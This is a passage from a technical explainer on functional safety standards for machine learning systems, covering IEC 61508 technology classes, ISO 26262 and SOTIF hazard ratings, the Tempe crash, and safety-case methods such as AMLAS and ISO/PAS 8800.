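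But a committee that distrusted AI for correcting faults is unlikely to have welcomed it for detecting people. According to Kenexis, the general objection is that nobody produces AI techniques systematically, and this applies to a trained network as much as to an expert system. The narrow reading fits the text better, but it doesn't get the camera guard approved, because the other tables still call for traceability, design reviews and coding standards, which nobody can apply to millions of weights.

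### Technology classes and usage levels

ISO and IEC addressed the gap in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces unchanged. A technical report gives information and sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. It sorts AI along two axes. One is the technology class, which depends on how far existing methods go:

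- Class I: engineers can develop and review the technology under existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows additional methods that would close the gap.

TR 5469 allows engineers to treat a machine learning model as class I if they set its parameters by hand, or if they can analyse and verify the learned parameters afterwards. One product can contain components of different classes. For example, the software library that does a neural network's multiplication and addition is ordinary code and belongs in class I, while the deep network running on it is more likely to be class II or III.

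The other axis is the usage level, which depends on where the AI is. The examples here come from the robot cell.

| Level | Position of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A camera network that stops the arm |
| A2 | Inside the system, but unable to make such decisions | A network that estimates wear on the contactors |
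| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A language model that writes the guard's control code |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions | A language model that suggests extra test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A program that plans the arm's movements, which changes how often parts jam and people enter |
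| D | Outside the safety function, and segregated so that it has no effect | A network that counts finished parts on a separate computer |

For class I, existing standards apply at every level. Class II needs additional requirements at levels A1 to C. According to the report, no suitable set of methods is known for class III at any of those levels. At level D the class doesn't matter, because engineers can show by conventional means that the AI cannot interfere. Level D is also the only level where the AI may keep learning after the system goes into use.

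### Four components in the grid

| Component | Level | Class | What the developers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-neuron network that limits the arm's speed | A1 | I | Existing standards |
| Camera guard | A1 | II, if the extra methods are good enough | Existing standards and additional methods |
| Language model that writes the guard's control code | B1 | II or III | Additional methods, if suitable ones exist |
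| Parts counter on a separate computer | D | Any | Proof of segregation |

The speed limiter for the arm on the 4-metre rail is a small network. An engineer can read its few weights and prove how it behaves at every position, so it qualifies as class I even if its weights came from training.

The camera guard closely resembles one of TR 5469's examples, a mobile robot in a warehouse. A neural network uses images from the robot's cameras to estimate the distance to whatever is in view. Conventional software turns the result into a three-dimensional picture and stops the motor if anything is too close. TR 5469 assigns the network to level A1 and class II and leaves the conventional software to existing standards. It assigns the same level and class to a car's pedestrian-detection network.

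The language model is harder to classify, and the report has no such example. The model belongs at level B because it never runs in the robot cell, and specifically at B1 because the code it writes controls when the arm stops. It can't be class I because nobody can trace its weights to requirements.

The argument for class II is that engineers can check the code instead of the model. They can trace each line to a requirement, review it, and measure how much of it the tests exercise, as they would with a colleague's code. For a few hundred lines, this argument seems sound to me. It is much weaker if the model produces 40,000 lines and the reviewers skim them, or if the same model also writes the tests. If the model misinterprets the half-second stopping requirement, it could make the same mistake in the code and the tests, and the faulty code would pass.

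### Three stages, from data to output

For technology that existing standards don't fully cover, TR 5469 divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, learning from that data and from human knowledge, and processing new inputs into outputs. For the camera guard, the stages are collecting pictures, training, and scoring each frame.

For each stage, the team works through the same steps:

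1. It chooses the properties the stage should have, such as robustness to small changes in the input.
2. It breaks each property down into specific topics.
3. It selects methods that address each topic.
4. It derives acceptance criteria from those methods, with limits where possible.
5. It combines the criteria in an overall argument that the remaining risk is acceptable by the same standards as for any other technology.

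In the car example, the team addresses one property, specifiability, by specifying the picture dataset and its labelling. For instance, two people independently label every picture, and a third labels a random 10%. If the third often disagrees with the other two, the labelling instructions are probably unclear.

The warehouse example also covers verifiability, which is whether the team can measure the network's performance. The team should define a correct output, state the range of inputs it will test, relate its measurements to existing standards for safety sensors, and decide in advance when to stop testing. It should also test several factors together, because a network may handle dim light and a dirty lens separately but fail when both are present.

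These are good questions, but the example doesn't answer them. It proposes measuring errors per pixel, per image, per sequence and per dataset, but doesn't specify how many errors are acceptable. Nemko, a testing and certification company, lists the lack of quantitative SIL mappings for AI among the report's limitations. Demonstrating SIL 2 by testing alone takes about 3 million failure-free hours, and neither example explains how much two labellers or a test plan could reduce that testing time.

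An annex of TR 5469 also reviews each of the software techniques in IEC 61508. Most of them apply to the code that runs a network, but coding standards are "very difficult" to apply to the model itself, and formal proof is hardly possible for a whole AI system. The annex also acknowledges that code coverage reveals less about a network than about conventional software. It says only that the disputed entry about fault correction is under review for a future edition.

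### From report to requirements in TS 22440

The report's successor is ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification, which can set requirements. Part 1 is to contain the requirements, Part 2 guidance on applying them, and Part 3 worked examples. The AI committee of ISO and IEC is developing the specification with the subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508.

Part 3 was still a committee draft in spring 2026. At this stage, national members comment on the text and may ask for substantial changes. According to ISO/IEC, voting and comments closed on 11 April 2026.

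The examples may be as important as the requirements. A rule that a team must use "suitable" methods would not make the camera guard any easier to assess. An example that covered one detector from its hazard analysis to its measured miss rate, and explained why that rate was low enough for SIL 2, would give assessors a basis for comparing other products.

### What changes in edition 3

The third edition of IEC 61508 adopts the three classes and calls them "software technology classes". In the draft that IEC circulated in 2025, the scope of Part 1 includes class I without further conditions and class II in combination with the additional requirements of TS 22440. It makes no such provision for class III.

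A note adds that the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. This makes sense because a processor wears out at the same rate whatever program it runs. But it could mislead a buyer, since a camera guard advertised as running on SIL 3 hardware may contain a network that has no integrity level.

The draft of Part 3, however, lists classes I, II and III in its scope without conditions, although a note refers readers to TR 5469 and TS 22440 for details. A developer could conclude that the ordinary software requirements are enough even for class III. That would contradict the definition of class III as technology that engineers cannot develop under existing standards. Part 3 is also meant to be used with Part 1, so Part 1's stricter condition should still apply. The mismatch looks like a drafting error, especially as the two drafts give different clause numbers for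 the same definitions.

Neither version provides methods for machine learning. According to the foreword to the Part 3 draft, IEC limited its coverage of AI to references in the scope that point to outside guidance. The headings in the draft's new annex on "data driven systems" concern configurable parameters, such as the settings an installer enters for a particular machine, so the annex doesn't appear to be about training models.

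As of mid-November 2026, IEC had not published the third edition. Voting on the final drafts closed on 13 November, and IEC's entry for Part 1 still listed the edition as in development. The summary of the final draft mentions a clarification of the scope regarding AI, and IEC's summary of Part 4 confirms the definitions of the three classes. Neither shows whether the committee resolved the conflict between Parts 1 and 3. The 2010 edition remains current until the new one appears. The class II route needs both the new edition and the requirements of TS 22440 to be in place.

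### Where does class II end?

The boundary between classes II and III determines whether a developer can use a network in a safety function, yet TR 5469 leaves it largely to judgement. By definition, the additional methods for class II must achieve the necessary risk reduction. But in both worked examples, TR 5469 assigns the network to class II because methods are available for each desired property, without showing that those methods reduce the risk enough.

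This is easy to satisfy, because researchers have published methods for almost every property of a neural network. If a list of methods is enough, hardly any network belongs in class III. The available methods include neuron coverage, which several studies found to be a poor indicator of whether tests will reveal errors.

The class should also depend on the integrity level. Suppose testing and careful data collection can show that the camera guard fails less than once in 100,000 hours. That is enough for SIL 1, but SIL 2 requires a failure rate ten times lower. The same network, with the same evidence, would then be class II for a machine that needs SIL 1 and class III for one that needs SIL 2. The grid has no axis for integrity level, so two competent assessors could disagree because they had different SILs in mind.

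Assigning a SIL also takes judgement, but assessors can measure the things they disagree about, such as how long an operator spends in the cell, and the outcome is a stricter requirement. Assigning a class under TR 5469 means judging whether a set of methods is good enough, and the developer may be left with no way to comply. TR 5469 presents its scheme only as an example of a classification, which is reasonable for a report. Once edition 3 uses the classes to define its scope, they will need firmer boundaries, and TS 22440 is the obvious place to set them.

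### No route for class III

Class III consists of technology for which nobody knows how to show a sufficient reduction in risk, so its developers cannot comply whatever they do. If someone finds a method that works, the technology moves to class II. Accepting it earlier would mean approving safety functions without evidence that they work.

The gap is harder to justify at level C, where the AI is outside the safety function. A class III program that plans the arm's movements may change how often people enter the cell. If it does, the grid lists no suitable methods, even though a conventional guard still stops the arm every time. If engineers designed the guard for the highest physically possible rate of entry, the program could no longer affect whether the guard is adequate, and there would be a good case for treating the program as level D.

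Changing the architecture can help at level A1 too. In the robot cell, the pressure-sensitive floor could meet the required SIL without the camera, which would then no longer be part of the safety function. Developers of a car that has to tell a child from a plastic bag don't have that option.

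## How do ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 treat a perception system that fails although nothing broke?

ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as its engineers designed it, such as when a camera's neural network misses a pedestrian in low sun. ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, covers malfunctions, such as a processor fault or a bug in the braking code.

### Two ways for emergency braking to go wrong

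Under ISO 26262, a team lists the ways a function could malfunction and rates each one in the driving situation where it would do harm. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* sets out the ratings:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain).
- Exposure is how often the car is in that situation, from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high).
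- Controllability is how well the people involved, usually the driver, can avoid the harm. It runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

The standard combines the ratings in a table, which amounts to adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower sums get the label QM (quality management), which means the maker's ordinary quality process is enough.

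Automatic emergency braking can brake without cause, or it can fail to brake. A team might rate these failures as follows, with a driverless car for comparison:

| Failure | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes hard on a motorway for no reason | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Doesn't brake for a pedestrian, driver present | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | ASIL A |
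| Doesn't brake for a pedestrian, no driver | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |

In a car with a driver, braking without cause gets a stricter safety integrity level than failing to brake, because it creates a danger that a car without the system wouldn't have. Motorway drivers very often have a vehicle behind them that can usually, but not always, stop in time. If the system fails to brake, the driver can still use the brake pedal, as in an older car.

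Teams could rate the second row differently. If a team thinks nearly all drivers would brake in time, controllability is C1, the sum is 6 and the result is QM. But emergency braking exists for drivers who aren't looking and so can't avoid the collision themselves, so another team could choose C3 and arrive at ASIL B. A driverless car depends on the system for every pedestrian it meets, so exposure and controllability both get the maximum rating.

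### Splitting an ASIL between two sensors

ASIL decomposition in ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a safety requirement between two independent elements, each of which can meet it alone. ASIL D can become C plus A, B plus B, or D plus QM, and ASIL C can become B plus A, or C plus QM.

Engineers could prevent braking without cause by letting the car brake only when both the radar and the camera report an obstacle. Either sensor can then prevent a false alarm, so the radar could take ASIL B and the camera ASIL A. However, the car would miss more obstacles. If each sensor independently misses 2% of pedestrians, the pair misses 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. SMIRK's anomaly detector also increased misses.

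For the driverless car, engineers might instead let either sensor trigger the brakes, splitting the ASIL D requirement into two ASIL B requirements. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) describes automated cars as combining ASIL D braking with ASIL B perception.

Splitting a safety requirement between two elements is valid only if no single cause can defeat both. Engineers know how to look for a shared power supply or software library. A gap in the training data shared by two networks is much harder to find. If none of the pictures show someone pushing a bicycle across a road at night, both networks may fail to recognize that person.

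### Which software techniques still work?

Part 6 of ISO 26262 lists the software techniques for each ASIL. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki examined how well the list in the 2011 edition applies to machine learning. They counted 75 techniques, 34 of which apply to single software units. They assumed that developers would use machine learning only inside units and connect the units with ordinary code. They then sorted the 34 techniques into those that work unchanged, those that need adapting and those that don't apply.

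About 40% of the techniques didn't apply to neural networks. For example, a rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no use in a network. Walk-throughs need adapting because reviewers can't read the weights. Boundary-value tests work unchanged because the tester doesn't have to look inside the network. Fault injection, in which testers break links or change weights at random, also works unchanged. Many highly recommended techniques still applied, but mostly at the lower ASILs.

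Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, went on to weight 83 methods by how strongly the standard recommends them:

| Situation | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can read the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, but nobody can read the implementation | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector has neither a full specification nor a readable implementation, so at most 26% of verification and 52% of testing can remain.

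The 2017 analysis proposed five changes to the standard:

- Widen the definition of a hazard to include harm without a malfunction, such as a driver who trusts the assistance too much.
- Require fault-finding tools made for machine learning, for instance to trace errors to bad training data.
- Stop requiring a complete specification where none is possible. Require partial ones instead (a pedestrian is under 9 feet tall), along with rules for training data and fault tolerance.
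- Discourage end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands and have no stable components to examine.
- State the purpose of each technique instead of details that suit languages such as C.

ISO 21448 now covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers training data. The third edition of ISO 26262 will also tailor Part 6 to machine learning and add guidelines for handling training data, according to UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262*. UL expected publication in 2027, and HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024) gave the last quarter of that year, subject to change.

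Both forecasts were made when the work began. The revision of Part 3, which contains the hazard analysis, started in October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. In June 2026 a committee began a technical report on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to cars, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

### Triggering conditions and the four areas

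ISO states that Part 6 of ISO 26262 does not address the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing is wrong. That exclusion mattered little for an airbag controller, but most of the danger in a camera system lies in its nominal performance. ISO 21448, published in 2022, fills this gap by addressing the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

The main concept in ISO 21448 is the triggering condition, a specific condition in a driving scenario that sets off a hazardous reaction by the system. For example, low sun is a triggering condition if the network was trained on few backlit images. Harm occurs only when low sun and this weakness in the network coincide, so engineers can prevent it by addressing either one, for example by adding backlit images to the training data or by keeping the function off at sunset.

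ISO 21448 divides all driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian on a crossing in daylight | Area 2: a pedestrian with low sun behind her |
| Unknown | Area 4: scenes nobody considered, which the car handles well | Area 3: scenes nobody considered, which lead to harm |

The aim is to make areas 2 and 3 small enough. The table has no example for area 3 because a scenario that has been written down is no longer unknown.

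The work then proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The team describes the function, its operational design domain (ODD) and its known limits.
2. It identifies hazards and sets acceptance criteria, which say how much remaining risk is tolerable.
3. It looks for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them.
4. It improves the sensors or software, restricts the ODD, or changes what the driver has to do.
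5. It tests the known hazardous scenarios, then searches for unknown ones with long drives and randomised simulations.
6. It compares the results with the criteria and decides on release.
7. It monitors cars in use and goes back to earlier steps when something new turns up.

A function rated QM under ISO 26262 can still require a review of its remaining risk under ISO 21448 (SOTIF). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework* gives the example of hands-off motorway driving that switches on where it shouldn't. The ISO 26262 analysis rated this event QM because the driver remains responsible. The SOTIF analysis rated it S2 and C2, which is enough to require the review however rare the situation is. The paper proposes checking the car's location with several different kinds of sensor.

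### From an acceptance criterion to a validation target

Acceptance criteria usually start from a comparison, such as requiring the system to be at least as safe as a competent human driver. Engineers then turn each criterion into a validation target, an amount of testing with a pass mark.

Suppose braking without cause may seriously injure someone at most once in 100 million hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. A car is close behind 20% of the time, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10% of those cases, and 5% of the collisions cause serious injury. The allowed rate of false braking is then

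10⁻⁸ / (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05) = 10⁻⁵ per hour.

By the zero-failure formula, the team needs 300,000 hours without false braking. Testing the injury rate directly would take 300 million hours, a thousand times as many.

The weak point is the assumption that a car is close behind in 20% of false alarms. If the false alarms come mainly from sign gantries on busy urban motorways, that share may be 80%. The system could then pass the test and still injure people at four times the permitted rate.

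### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, investigated. The car was travelling at about 45 mph, and its driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The log shows how it classified her:

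| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the same two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
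| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The sensors detected the pedestrian about 110 metres away. Within the system's braking limits, the car needed roughly 40 metres to stop. But the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her classification, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. By the time it placed her fully in the car's path, she was about 22 metres away.

The software then suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the system still couldn't avoid the collision within its limits, and it was designed not to brake fully if doing so would only soften the impact. It planned a gentle slowdown and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

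In SOTIF terms, the triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The functional insufficiencies were the unstable classification, the discarded positions, a design that did not consider jaywalkers, and the suppressed braking. Only the unstable classification was a perception problem. The other three were design rules that the software followed, so checking the code against its design would not have exposed them.

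The organisational failures were separate:

- Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it. The two radars shared a frequency, and the brakes couldn't rank competing commands. Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the rest.
- Uber had removed the second operator and rarely checked what the remaining one did. She spent 34% of the moving time looking down, her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up about one second before impact. NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.
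- The company lacked risk assessment mechanisms and staff with a background in safety management.

Uber later kept the position history, removed the delay and left Volvo's braking on. It reported that in a re-simulation the new software braked more than four seconds before the original time of impact. That is weak evidence of general improvement, because Uber ran the simulation itself and used the crash that had exposed the problems.

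The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. But people often cross roads away from crosswalks, so an ordinary analysis should have put this scenario in area 2 before the first drive.

### How many hazards remain unknown?

Critics of the SOTIF approach object that no test can show how many scenarios remain in area 3. A team that finds no new hazard in a month of driving may have already found them all, or may have driven only on roads where the remaining ones rarely occur.

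One approach is to share scenario databases, so that every developer can test the scenarios any of them has encountered. This moves scenarios from unknown to known, but a database contains only what somebody has seen or imagined. Salako and Muhammad also cite an argument that scenario-based testing needs a better statistical basis for deciding when to stop.

Statisticians can estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new kind without knowing what that kind is. A method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. If a fleet records 1,000 unexpected events and 30 kinds occurred only once, the next event has about a 3% chance of being a new kind. With one unexpected event every 1,000 kilometres, a new kind would turn up about every 33,000 kilometres. The estimate does not show how dangerous the new kind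 will be, and it leaves out pedestrians whom neither the car nor the driver noticed.

A team can also use test drives that resemble real use to put an upper bound on the total rate of hazardous behaviour, from known and unknown causes together, without counting scenarios. This takes an enormous test mileage, and the team has to start again when the software changes.

Field monitoring spreads that effort over the cars' working life. Salako and Muhammad describe doing this in stages, with safe operation of a small fleet justifying a larger one. But if a car brakes and nothing happens, nobody knows whether it had to brake, so analysts must work out what would have happened if it hadn't. Logs that don't separate false alarms from misses can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Monitoring may also reveal a hazard only after it has hurt someone.

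### Controllability without a driver

ISO 26262's controllability classes assume an attentive driver. For a driverless car, a team could rate every hazard C3, but that would hide the difference between a car with a good backup system and one with none.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes two additional measures. Transferability is how reliably the car can hand over to a fallback and reach a safe state in time, rated from T0 (seamless) to T3 (no usable fallback). Predictability is how well pedestrians and other drivers can anticipate what the car will do.

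Teams would assign the transferability class for a stated fault and stated conditions, using the lower confidence limit of the measured success rate. They would then compare it with the class the car was designed for. A car designed for T1 might achieve only T2 on roads with blocked shoulders, and its developers would then have to qualify the claim, test more or exclude those roads.

Reporting fallback performance this way would help an assessor, but using it to lower an ASIL would be a mistake. Under ISO 26262, teams rate a hazard as if the system had no safety mechanisms of its own. Otherwise the fallback would count twice, first to reduce the requirement and then to meet it. The fallback also has to activate, and in Tempe the system reported no fault, so a fallback triggered only by a reported fault would not have activated.

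## Can a safety argument replace a list of prescribed methods?

ISO 26262 lists software techniques for each ASIL, but many of them don't fit a neural network. A goal-based standard lets developers choose the techniques but requires them to argue, with evidence, that their system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument and its evidence form a safety case. According to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety cases.

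An assessor applying a prescriptive standard might ask whether the tests ran every branch of the program, while one applying a goal-based standard asks for reasons to believe the program is safe, which may include branch coverage. The difference is one of degree, because IEC 61508 also lets a team that gives good reasons skip a highly recommended technique.

### An argument for a pedestrian detector

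Suppose a carmaker wants to show that the pedestrian detector in its emergency braking system works well enough. The main claim is that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians who step in front of the car. The context limits this claim to city streets in daylight, speeds up to 50 km/h and one type of camera. Four sub-claims support it:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
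| One miss in 1,000 is low enough | Hazard analysis, which assumes that half of all drivers would brake anyway | Drivers may pay less attention once they have the system |
| The test encounters resemble real ones | Comparison with recordings from 12 cities | Nobody in the tests pushes a bicycle |
| The detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 people in such encounters | 3,000 independent encounters without a miss | The team tried four versions of the network on the same encounters |
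| The detector in the car behaves like the one in the test | Identical outputs for 10,000 pictures on both computers | The test camera had a clean lens |

The main claim depends on all four sub-claims. If nobody in the tests pushes a bicycle, 3,000 successful encounters are no evidence of how the car responds to people who do. The team can test the car with such people, exclude them from the claim, or record the doubt and explain why the remaining risk is tolerable. Excluding them would make the argument correct without making the street safer, so an assessor should also check that the context still matches how people will use the car.

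Engineers often draw safety arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with linked boxes for claims, context and evidence. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) point out that GSN gives little guidance on judging whether the evidence is good enough. They add that teams sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

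### AMLAS and its six stages

AMLAS, the University of York's method, builds the argument during development. The first version appeared as Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It provides argument templates whose blanks the team fills in, and Borg and colleagues, who used it for the SMIRK braking system, count 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces. Paterson and colleagues explain the stages with a detector for stop signs:

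1. Scoping. The team derives requirements for the component from the vehicle's hazards, whatever technology the component uses. The detector must find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, report a non-existent one in less than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.
2. Machine learning requirements. The team translates these into measures that suit a network. Here it requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and errors of position. The network must also reach this score in specified amounts of rain, fog and glare, and with damaged or partly hidden signs.
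3. Data. The team writes requirements for the data and checks the data against them. In the example, the pictures come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that British roads don't have.
4. Model learning. Developers log each design decision and its reasons, test several candidate networks, and choose the one with the best balance between missed and false signs.
5. Verification. People independent of the developers test the network on difficult cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog. They also measure how thick the fog can get before the score drops below 0.90, and compare this with the fog the car is likely to meet.
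6. Deployment. The team tests the network as part of the whole vehicle and records its erroneous outputs.

The translation in stage 2 shows how an argument can expose an assumption. A detector that finds 90% of stop signs and never reports a false one has an average precision of 0.90, so it would meet the machine learning requirement but not the original requirement of 95%. A team with a list of techniques could tick off "measure average precision" and miss this problem. The AMLAS template has a separate claim that the translation is valid, so an assessor knows where to look for it. In the example, the developers also compare the candidates directly on missed and false signs, which would reveal the problem.

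The limit on false detections also needs further argument. At 30 frames per second, a 1% limit allows about 1,000 false stop signs an hour. This is acceptable only if the driving software waits for detections in several frames before braking, and even then some false detections may get through because consecutive frames tend to share errors.

### Extending AMLAS to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward for good results, so there is no fixed set of labelled pictures to check. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the team write three plans in stage 3, for training, internal testing and verification. The verification team keeps its plan hidden from the developers.

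Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending too long in unsafe zones. It produced these results:

| Requirement | Developers' test, 1,000 runs | Verification, 500 random starts | Verification, 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in at least 60% of runs | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spends at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 on average | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average |
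| Hits the obstacle in at most 10% of runs | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the random tests but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3. The result is a good argument for having independent verifiers who try to find failures.

The earlier passes were also weaker than they look. With 1,000 runs, a result of 60.2% is consistent with a true success rate of 57%. The limit of 20 time steps applies to every mission, and many missions could exceed it even though the average is 16. The printed formulas for the formal check swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so the first formula requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, because the reported results make sense, but it shows that someone has to check even a mathematical requirement against the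 sentence it came from.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for cars

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 as a publicly available specification, which it can issue before there is agreement on a full standard. According to ISO, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for anyone to write detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore concentrates on principles for building a safety argument for each project.

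The specification applies to AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. It covers three causes of dangerous behaviour in the AI elements, which ISO calls output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. For a pedestrian detector, these could be a pedestrian missed in low sun, a bug in the code that prepares the training images, and a failed memory cell.

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. ISO 26262 still covers conventional code that resizes the camera picture, even if that code is part of the AI system. The older standards also still cover the vehicle's hazard analysis. Unlike ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 also covers AI that doesn't have to understand the car's surroundings, such as a network that optimises an engine.

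The lifecycle begins with the safety argument and the AI safety requirements. Data collection, development, verification, validation and on-road monitoring follow in that order. If engineers can't get the network to meet a requirement, they can go back and change the vehicle, for example by adding another sensor or restricting where the function works. A modified AI system needs approval again before it returns to the road.

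### Deriving AI safety requirements

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* works through the derivation for hands-off motorway driving, starting from its proposal to check the car's location with several kinds of sensor. The detailed requirements come from different sources:

- Desired properties of the AI: at least 99% of decisions about whether the car is on a permitted road are correct, with at most one wrong decision in ten hours. GPS errors of up to 5 metres reduce accuracy by less than 1%.
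- Safety analysis: the software calculates its confidence at least five times a second. If this falls below 0.80, the car alerts the driver and starts to slow down within 100 milliseconds.
- Known weaknesses: the system checks the calibration of its sensors every ten minutes.
- Measures outside the car: the system updates its map every 24 hours.

The example is only a proof of concept, and its numbers need revision. If every update counts as a decision, the software makes five decisions a second, or 180,000 in ten hours. The 99% accuracy limit would allow 1,800 wrong decisions in that time, but the other limit allows only one, so the accuracy limit is redundant.

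The paper proposes comparing the results with a target for the whole vehicle, for example at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one wrong decision in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so the requirements can meet the target only if at most one wrong decision in 1,000 leads to an undesired event. That may be true, since the driver and other safeguards can intervene, but the safety argument must include it as a claim with its own evidence.

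ISO/PAS 8800 devotes a clause to the safety argument. The clause covers the argument's context, the types of evidence, how numerical targets and qualitative reasoning work together, and the evaluation of the finished argument. An annex contains an example.

### A battery charge estimator as a test case

An electric car estimates how full its battery is. If the estimate is too low, the car may keep charging a full battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) examines how an independent assessor could evaluate a neural network that estimates the charge from voltage, current and temperature.

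They placed the network in a safety cage, a conventional monitor that reads the voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate. The monitor falls under ISO 26262 and the network under ISO/PAS 8800. Since the estimator acts as a sensor, they went through the typical sensor faults listed in ISO 26262, such as a constant offset or a stuck signal, and identified which ones the monitor could handle. They then looked for tests of the network that would cover the rest.

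Skoglund and colleagues simulated stuck bits. The computer stores each input as 64 bits, and in each test they fixed one bit at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge of the battery. They tested both values for bits 3 to 64 of all three inputs, 372 combinations in total, and compared the estimates with those from intact data.

Faults in the exponent, the bits that determine a number's size, had the largest effect. The program scales all inputs to between 0 and 1. If bit 11 sticks at 1, a scaled voltage of 0.3 becomes 1.2. For voltage, this fault had a large effect only below about 44% charge, when the scaled value was under 0.5. Above that level the bit was already 1, so a test on a nearly full battery would have missed the fault.

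Voltage faults caused the largest errors in the estimates and temperature faults the smallest. But when bits stuck at 0, the temperature input changed most. The network apparently gives temperature less weight, which an engineer couldn't have learned from the input data alone.

A simple range check would let the monitor catch the value of 1.2 in the experiments, because scaled inputs never exceed 1. But if a high exponent bit sticks at 0, the value falls almost to zero, which is within the range, so the monitor would also have to check for sudden changes. Skoglund and colleagues leave evaluating the monitor to future work.

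The study's error measure treats overestimates and underestimates alike, although the study describes underestimates as more dangerous. The network's training data also contain six discharge cycles but no charging, which is when overcharging would happen. The study gives assessors a sensible division of work between the two documents, but these gaps leave it far from a complete safety argument for the estimator.

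ISO changed the status of ISO/PAS 8800 to "to be revised" on 10 February 2026. The register lists two successors, provisional projects for a Part 1 and a Part 2, but both are marked as abandoned. It lists no other replacement, so the 2024 edition remains the one to use.

### UL 4600, a standard for the argument itself

Underwriters Laboratories (2020) published the first edition of UL 4600 for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The standard sets requirements for the safety case rather than for the vehicle. According to UL, it has no pass/fail criteria for safety, sets no acceptable level of risk and requires no particular technology.

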